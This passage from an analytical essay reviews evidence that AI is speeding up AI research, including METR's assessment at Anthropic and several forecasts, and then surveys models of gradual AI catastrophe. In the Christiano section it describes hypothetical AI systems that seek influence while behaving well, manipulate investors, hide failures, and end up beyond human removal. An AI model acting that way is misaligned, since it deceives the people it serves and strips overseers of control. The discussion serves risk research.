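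The threshold is no more certain than the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that all algorithmic improvements together make AI ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. Changing this one estimate would therefore make the 9% high enough for acceleration.

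Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows spending on AI for the median OpenAI researcher rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day in late August, which would be $150,000 a year at 250 working days. If companies now need much more effort for the same rate of progress, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

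Gundlach and colleagues' results might also raise the threshold. If some algorithmic gains appear only when companies use more computing power, better algorithms alone will add fewer points than the model assumes. If they add half as many, each extra point would have to increase research effort by about 31%.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate how much capability increases research effort. A company can get more research out of AI by using a better model or by running more copies of the same one. Older data suggest that one extra point on the index is equivalent to running about 16% to 35% more copies. For each point to raise total research effort by 15%, companies would have to spend about half their research budget on running AI if the true figure is 35%, and all of it if the figure is 16%. Companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it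 is probably still low compared with the shares spent on people and experiments. A low share makes it less likely that the loop has already crossed the threshold, but the share appears to be rising fast.

Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a short METR note with the same title as the paper. They review the main reasons an acceleration might stall, find none of the evidence overwhelming, and conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI. They could also give similar teams different amounts of computing power and AI help, then compare the teams' progress.

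## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Until late 2026, nearly all the evidence about AI's effect on AI research inside the leading companies came from the companies themselves. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR access to internal data. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed around 15 employees and examined figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It tentatively attributes most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, to AI.

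METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

### Where the figure of two comes from

The public part of the case depends mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models gained points before and after October 2025. Its central estimate was that they gained points 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic makes roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

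The interval covers only statistical noise in one version of the analysis. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the scores in other reasonable ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to real progress. If the first explanation is right, the true figure for Anthropic is probably below 1.9.

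Including unreleased models also changes the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend. People outside the companies may therefore not notice an acceleration until months after it has begun.

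The index is also becoming less reliable for the best models, because they get nearly full marks on many of its benchmarks. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

METR's 80% figure is a judgment, and is less certain than the acceleration itself. The team was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster. It thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI explained most of the extra speed a year later. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". The speed-up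 therefore came mostly from people working with AI, and a company can get a large speed-up long before its AI can design a successor unaided.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping competitors move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

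Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a list of the methods that were working would be valuable to its rivals. Still, the redactions make some of METR's conclusions much harder to check than others. Readers can examine how the benchmark estimate changes with the method, but they can't do this for the 80% figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and readers can't examine that finding in this way either. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

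In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was more specific, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

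METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. None of this is a strong reason to think METR's number is too high. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed.

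### More code, faster experiments and better choices

Researchers can test an AI most easily on tasks that a computer can mark, but success on these tasks can exaggerate how useful the AI is. In March 2026, METR asked software maintainers to review code that recent AI agents had written for their projects as part of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. All the code had passed the automatic tests, but *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of it. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read or fit badly with the rest of a project.

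Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity. When code becomes easier to produce, people also write programs they would not have bothered with before, and these are usually worth less. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) tried to adjust for this using standard economic assumptions, and concluded that coding agents alone had plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

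Claude has improved even faster at carrying out well-defined experiments. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. Less than a year later, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But most researchers don't spend their whole week on problems like this, so a 52-fold gain on one step may save little time overall.

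Researchers also have to decide what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. These percentages can't show that Claude had better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong. The improvement between models is more informative, provided Claude is fair when it judges other Claude models.

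A fairer test would give people and AI models the same open-ended research tasks. Both would design experiments and draw conclusions, but the same coding agent would run all the experiments so that the results did not depend on who was better at programming.

An AI that chose experiments better than people do would weaken one of the main reasons to expect a bottleneck. If it learned as much from one experiment as a person learns from two, it would need only half the computing power. Its ability to choose which question deserves a year of work is harder to test, because nobody knows whether the choice was right until long afterwards.

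Anthropic has also tried giving an entire research project to a group of AI agents, asking them to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The winning method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Whitfill and Wu worried about this sort of failure when they asked whether small experiments are informative enough.

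### Can staff tell how much faster they are?

The best-designed study of AI's effect on programmers found that it slowed them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and they took 19% longer when they could. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and even afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

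The 19% figure is out of date, because the developers used tools from early 2025, before AI agents could work alone for hours. But their mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

Cunningham and colleagues' calculation used an estimate from one of these surveys that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

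METR had criticised an earlier survey that Anthropic used in February 2026 to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

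In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a demanding test for a fourfold productivity gain. Anthropic would have to do equally well if it gave up AI completely but its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt considered this very unlikely. A comment on the essay quotes a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times for all work and 1.75 times for research engineering.

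The difference matters in Greenblatt's own model, which makes software progress proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research computing power to the power of 0.45. If computing power stayed the same, making people 1.55 times as fast would make software progress only about 1.3 times as fast, whereas making them four times as fast would more than double the speed of progress.

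Greenblatt was right to distrust the survey, but he underestimated how quickly progress would speed up. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Another approach is to count discoveries. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026) uses public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models have made discoveries more frequent. These records don't depend on researchers' impressions of their own productivity, but they have other weaknesses. Researchers may publish months after a discovery, companies may keep their best algorithms secret, and a simple count gives a minor result the same weight as a major one. The METR note appeared in August, before the hundreds of mathematical results that alarmed Christiano. Those results are strong evidence that AI can make discoveries,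 but a proof is easier to check than a new way to train a model, so the rate of discovery in mathematics may be a poor guide to the rate in AI research.

### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that AI must have sped up the company's researchers by far more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates a speedup of about ten times.

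Cotra starts from the fact that models improve through larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about METR's figures, she uses a range of two to three.

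Better algorithms come from researchers and the computing power they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress depends on the square root of research labour. Algorithms then improve two to three times as fast only if labour becomes four to nine times as productive. She raises this to roughly ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed up their own work about 12-fold. This is close to Cotra's figure, but the 2025 trial made people distrust staff reports of this kind.

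Cotra then says that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year. For example, suppose each doubling of the pace of research requires the same amount of progress. If the first doubling took a year, the second would take six months, the third three months, and so on, so all the doublings after the first would fit into the following year.

That example assumes that AI caused all of the first doubling, which METR didn't find, and that each later doubling is no harder, which nobody has shown. The figure of ten also depends on assumptions. A smaller speed-up would have been enough to double progress if researchers could easily replace experiments with careful thought, while no speed-up would have been enough if they couldn't replace them at all.

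In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) questions whether computing power for experiments stayed on its earlier trend. He points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but training compute is separate from compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, tripling software progress requires researchers to become more than seven times as productive if their computing power stays the same, but only three times as productive if it also triples. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration after allowing for extra research compute.

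His argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, and only the company's accounts could show how far it did so. AI might also deserve some credit for the extra computing power if Anthropic bought it because AI had made it more useful. Separating the effect of AI from that of computing power still matters for predicting the next few years, because a company can copy an AI researcher in minutes but can't keep tripling its supply of chips whenever it wants to go faster.

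### Naam's case for diminishing returns

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, known for predicting the fall in the price of solar power, expects extremely rapid AI progress but no intelligence explosion. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop has about 0.1 to 0.2 of the strength it would need to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate was 0.56.

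Like Thorstad, Naam argues that research brings sharply diminishing returns, and he thinks companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. On this view, a company could automate much of its research and still improve its models at about the same rate, because the extra effort would only make up for the research getting harder.

Naam also argued that progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. That claim became harder to defend nearly six weeks later, when METR published its assessment. If METR is right, AI more than offset the growing difficulty of the problems, and the pace of progress roughly doubled. Naam's estimate of the feedback loop's strength may also be too low if it relies on data from before the latest internal models.

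METR's result doesn't refute Naam's main claim, because a feedback loop with half the strength needed for an explosion can still make progress much faster for a while. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published the essay, was agnostic about an explosion and doubted that the question mattered much in practice, since he expects AI to become far more capable than people either way. He may be right about 2040, but the question matters much more over the next two or three years, when the speed of progress will determine how long companies have to find and correct dangerous behaviour.

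### How forecasters responded

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the measurable parts of the scenario were happening at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026), and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. By August, the group had moved its forecasts only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

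Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds within days of the METR report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they took METR's figures to mean that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) That speedup came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November 2026 below 4%.

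All the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks. They tried several ways to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive:

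| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the growth in staff's own reports of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |

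Most of the estimates rely on data from one company, and some use the same METR estimate, so they are not independent confirmations of each other. If the METR estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early. The February date also comes from the small minority of simulations that matched a result that was very unlikely under the model. When Lifland and colleagues also required the effect to have been only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the model gave a later date. They investigated why their model had failed but did not reach a strong conclusion.

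Other forecasters had expected much slower change. In METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. A twofold acceleration at one company in 2026 doesn't settle whether that will happen, but both groups would probably give higher figures today.

AI researchers had expected slower change too. In the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, though the date depended heavily on how the question was worded. The AI Futures Project gives a similar chance of reaching a comparable milestone about twenty years earlier. The survey took place three years before METR's report, so many of the researchers might give earlier dates now, but the gap is far too large for one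 new measurement to close.

### Could the speed-up sustain itself?

AI can double the pace of research without starting a process that keeps accelerating. Suppose an AI company's algorithms used to double in efficiency every 12 months, and a new research tool cuts this to six. If each later doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, as it would with a total elasticity of 0.8, the next four take about 6.9, 7.9, 9.1 and 10.5 months. After five doublings in a little over three years, the company would be back to its original pace of one every 12 months. During the first year, an outside evaluator would see much the same improvement as at a company entering an intelligence explosion.

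To tell the two companies apart, the evaluator would need to know whether the speed-up kept growing when outside inputs stayed the same. METR's central figure compares average rates over two periods, so it can't show this directly. Outside inputs also didn't stay the same, because Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout.

Tom Davidson and Eth had argued that better software might be enough for an intelligence explosion. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI has to do more research, that research has to increase the total research effort, and the extra effort has to produce more capable AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the evidence for the first link is now much stronger, because a moderate rise in the capabilities index brought a large rise in the amount of research AI could do.

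The second link is less certain. A doubling caused by AI counts against the most pessimistic views, because faster researchers would have made little difference if experiments had been a strict bottleneck. But a shortage of computing power could still appear later. A laboratory with enough chips for its researchers to work twice as fast may have far too few for them to work twenty times as fast. Some algorithms may also become useful only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found. METR's conclusion that it could see no obvious bottleneck for a year is some evidence against an early stall, although Anthropic removed the details behind it.

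Davidson changed his view of the third link only a little. Some of the recent progress came from new methods, such as reinforcement learning, that made improvement easier. He notes that if AI did less of the work than METR thinks, the same research effort must have produced more progress than people expected, which makes the third link look stronger. But a new method can be a one-time gain, and nobody knows whether researchers will find another when its benefits run out.

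Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. This seems to fit the evidence better than either Cotra's naive extrapolation or Naam's estimate that the feedback loop is many times too weak to sustain itself. Davidson also thinks that even without a self-sustaining loop, full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast, and that society could not cope with that pace.

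## How could catastrophe come without a sudden leap in intelligence?

If Naam is right that the feedback loop in AI research will stay too weak to sustain itself, AI will keep improving without an explosion and no single system will gain an unassailable lead. That would remove most of the case for singularity-driven risk. But companies and governments would still hand more of their work to AI every year, and some researchers think this could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

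*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how AI could cause a catastrophe gradually. On its accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years, until a shock that it could once have survived makes it collapse permanently. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which the harm comes from the total of many greenhouse gas emissions that each matter little. The paper contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes one abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

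The hypotheses also differ in how the damage spreads. A superintelligence could reach almost every part of society by itself. In the accumulative case, each AI system harms only the part of society it works in, and the harm spreads because the parts depend on each other. Banks need electricity, for example, and hospitals need communications. A successful ban on superintelligence would prevent the decisive catastrophe but might do little to prevent the accumulative one.

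### The road to the blackout

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", where MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and the infringement of rights.

By 2040 in this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Few new jobs have replaced them, because AI systems also maintain and improve AI. A basic income could have helped, but companies resisted the taxes that would have paid for it. The richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Trading programs react to one another faster than people can follow, which makes markets less stable. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led bloc.

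Politics deteriorates at the same time. AI produces propaganda to suit each reader's prejudices, and people can no longer tell which recordings and documents are genuine. Governments watch their citizens more closely. Some resist, which leads to more surveillance, and others stop saying what they think.

The military part of this account is the least developed. Kasirzadeh notes that armies' use of AI affects both what developers build and the balance of power between countries. In her scenario, attackers also take over household devices such as fridges to disrupt power grids and communication networks, and small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

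Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets crash. Riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI errors that were minor in normal conditions spread through hospitals and communications. Each government is too busy with its own crisis to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

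A blackout on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the blackout itself accounts for much of the harm in this scenario. The earlier damage matters if it makes such shocks more frequent or recovery less likely. Suppose a severe shock occurs once every 20 years on average and society fails to recover from one in 1,000. The risk of permanent collapse is then one in 20,000 per year. If shocks become twice as frequent and society fails to recover from one in 50, the risk rises 40-fold to one in 500 per year, although most years would still pass without a severe shock.

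### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* why some systems are prone to disasters that nobody foresees. One of his main examples was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to believe it had closed. They also concluded from other instruments that the reactor had too much cooling water, so they cut the supply when the reactor needed more.

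Perrow thought that serious accidents were inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts affect one another in ways that designers did not expect and operators cannot see. It is tightly coupled if each event follows the last too quickly for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture doesn't close the library. A nuclear reactor is complex and tightly coupled. Extra safety devices don't always help, because they add more parts that can interact.

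*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this way of thinking to AI and stresses that accidents can occur even when no component has failed. For example, ten banks might use AI programs that sell shares whenever prices fall sharply. Each program would correctly limit its own bank's losses, but if all ten sold at once, prices would collapse. An engineer who tested the programs one at a time would find nothing wrong.

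Perrow may have been too pessimistic. Air traffic controllers and the crews of aircraft carriers run complex, tightly coupled operations with very few disasters. But these organisations have a chain of command and long practice at the same tasks. An economy full of AI agents would have nobody in charge of the whole, and the agents would change every few months. Still, AI's complexity alone doesn't make disaster inevitable. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reasonably ask anyone who applies Perrow's theory to AI to describe the specific interactions that would cause the accident.

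### How far one failure spreads

A simple model shows why tight coupling also makes the risk hard to estimate. Suppose each failure triggers m further failures on average. The first failure causes m more, those cause m² more between them, and so on. As long as m is below 1, the expected total, counting the first failure, is:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − m)

The table shows this total for three values of m. The other two columns are based on the assumption that failures trigger one another independently, so the number each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent random events.

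| m | Failures that trigger no others | Expected total | Chance that one failure leads to more than 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2 | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 41% | 10 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 100 | about 1 in 60 |

When m, the average number of further failures that each failure triggers, rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the share of failures that trigger no others barely changes, so an engineer who deals with everyday faults might notice nothing. But the expected number of failures in a cascade becomes ten times as large, and a cascade of more than 1,000 failures becomes well over a thousand times as likely. If m is above 1, some cascades continue until almost nothing is left to fail.

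A small error in measuring m can therefore make an estimate of the risk badly wrong. Suppose researchers study 100 failures and find that they directly triggered 95 others. Their best estimate of m is 0.95, which gives an expected total of 20 failures. But the 95% confidence interval for m runs from about 0.76 to 1.14, so the expected total could be as low as four or have no limit. With 10,000 failures, the interval would still run from 0.93 to 0.97, which gives an expected total of between 14 and 33. Nobody has comparable records of AI systems causing failures in one another, and m could change while researchers were collecting them.

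In the model, slow damage could also have a sudden effect. If years of growing dependence on AI raise m from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected total rises only from 2 to 2.5, but if the same added dependence raises m from 0.89 to 0.99, the total rises from about 9 to 100. Real cascades are less regular, because engineers can isolate a failing part, which lowers m, and a long crisis can exhaust backup systems, which raises it.

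### Thresholds

Some systems hardly change under growing stress until the stress passes a certain point, and then they change completely. A bank, for example, can slowly lose its customers' confidence over months and then lose its deposits in a day.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes this mathematically. In the model, one number varies at random. While it stays below a critical value, the AI system remains in a safe state and causes no loss. Once it passes that value, the system jumps to a different state and the loss can be enormous. The probability of an extreme loss depends mostly on how likely the number is to pass the critical value.

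Suppose the stress on a power grid follows a bell curve from year to year, and the grid collapses if the stress is more than three standard deviations above its current average. The chance of collapse in any year is about one in 740. If the average stress rises by one standard deviation, the chance becomes about one in 44. The grid would still work normally in almost every year, so its past performance would give little warning that the risk had risen 17-fold.

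Perrier doesn't fit the model to any data and leaves open what the number represents, which might be the computing power that developers use, how independently the AI acts or how intensely people attack it. The central result also assumes that losses grow without limit just past the threshold. In the paper's worked example, the system instead moves further from safety as the number rises above the threshold, so extreme losses are likely only if the number can take extreme values. The model shows what researchers would have to measure, but it gives no evidence that AI has such a threshold.

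### Would society recover?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to the COVID pandemic, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

This is a good reason to think a collapse would spread, but a weaker reason to think it would last. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, partly because the same connections let countries import vaccines and equipment they couldn't make themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many different places and circumstances, and that some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. So they want separate evidence that harm would spread, that attempts to stop it would fail, and that survivors could not rebuild. Baum made a similar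 point about nuclear war.

A permanent catastrophe is easier to explain if society never collapses. Survivors of a collapse could try to rebuild, but people in a rich and orderly society might not try to change it until it was too late.

### Getting what we can measure

Christiano described such a future in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He began by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. A campaign that wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. But trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because success is hard to measure. Machine learning makes it much easier to reach measurable goals, so Christiano expected those goals to have more and more influence on society.

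For example, a police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime might hide its failures and discourage complaints. Investors might grow richer on paper while their AI advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is having an effect on the world. For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for people to correct without AI, and that AI would also work towards something easy to measure. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

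The second half of Christiano's essay describes a more violent catastrophe. Training might produce some AI systems that seek influence and behave well only because good behaviour gains them more of it. Such systems would be useful for years. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might come when people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. A few systems would go wrong, the disruption would push others into conditions unlike those in their training, and they would go wrong too. This resembles one of Perrow's accidents, except that people would be left with capable systems they couldn't get rid of. Christiano therefore explains better than Kasirzadeh why the damage would be permanent, but his explanation, like Carlsmith's argument, depends on AI that seeks power.

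In the discussion below *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that such a halfway state could last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had already lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly all control over the future. Christiano had said earlier in the discussion that he expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the singularity, so the gradual part might look brief to an onlooker. His essay is often treated as the standard alternative to a sudden takeover, but he thought the gradual decline would probably lead quite quickly into an intelligence explosion. He also thought at the time that people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

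### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could permanently lose control even if no AI seeks power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

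In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies need people to make things and to buy them. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future with AI to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxpayers and can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

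If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, companies that keep their human staff will lose business to competitors that use AI. People will have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, which will make them easier to replace. Governments will get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers. Automated surveillance and weapons will let governments put down protests without asking soldiers to fire on a crowd.

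Culture could change in a similar way. A movement that destroyed its own followers used to die out with them, which limited how harmful it could become. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, that limit may disappear.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. If people started with all the income, and total income grew 100-fold while theirs tripled, their share would fall to 3%. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

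Using one institution to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen a generous income. The citizens then live on money from a government that no longer needs their taxes or work for its revenue. If it stopped listening to them, they couldn't threaten to withhold either.

How well people are treated depends less on their usefulness than this argument implies. Pensioners do little paid work, but they have votes and receive large public benefits. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a stable democracy. One possible reply is that pensioners live among workers whom the state needs, and that Norway was already a democracy when it found oil. These examples suggest that good institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them, but they don't show how long institutions would last if hardly anyone's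 work was needed.

Sienicki and Sienicki would count handing decisions to AI as permanent disempowerment only if people had also lost every realistic means of taking the decisions back. If voters could still elect a government that replaced the AI systems in its ministries, and the ministries could work without them, the loss would be reversible.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that feedback in their accounts only makes things worse. History has many examples of feedback in the other direction. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike, partly to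 demand rules on the use of AI. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow the same path. The European Union has stricter AI laws and strong social protection, China's ruling party controls how companies use AI, and the United States has largely relied on voluntary measures. These differences matter because Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that is global as well as permanent.

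His criticism is fair to Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which resistance mostly leads to more surveillance. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The historical cases are also mixed evidence. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. The screenwriters could bargain because the studios needed scripts. A strike has much less force against an employer who no longer needs the strikers, so people would have the most power to resist early on, when the danger was least obvious.

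Resistance to AI could also destabilise society. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost their work to it. He also says that fear of AI's coming effects could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank. Such a conflict might stop gradual disempowerment, or it might add to the disruptions that weaken society.

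### How capable would the AI have to be?

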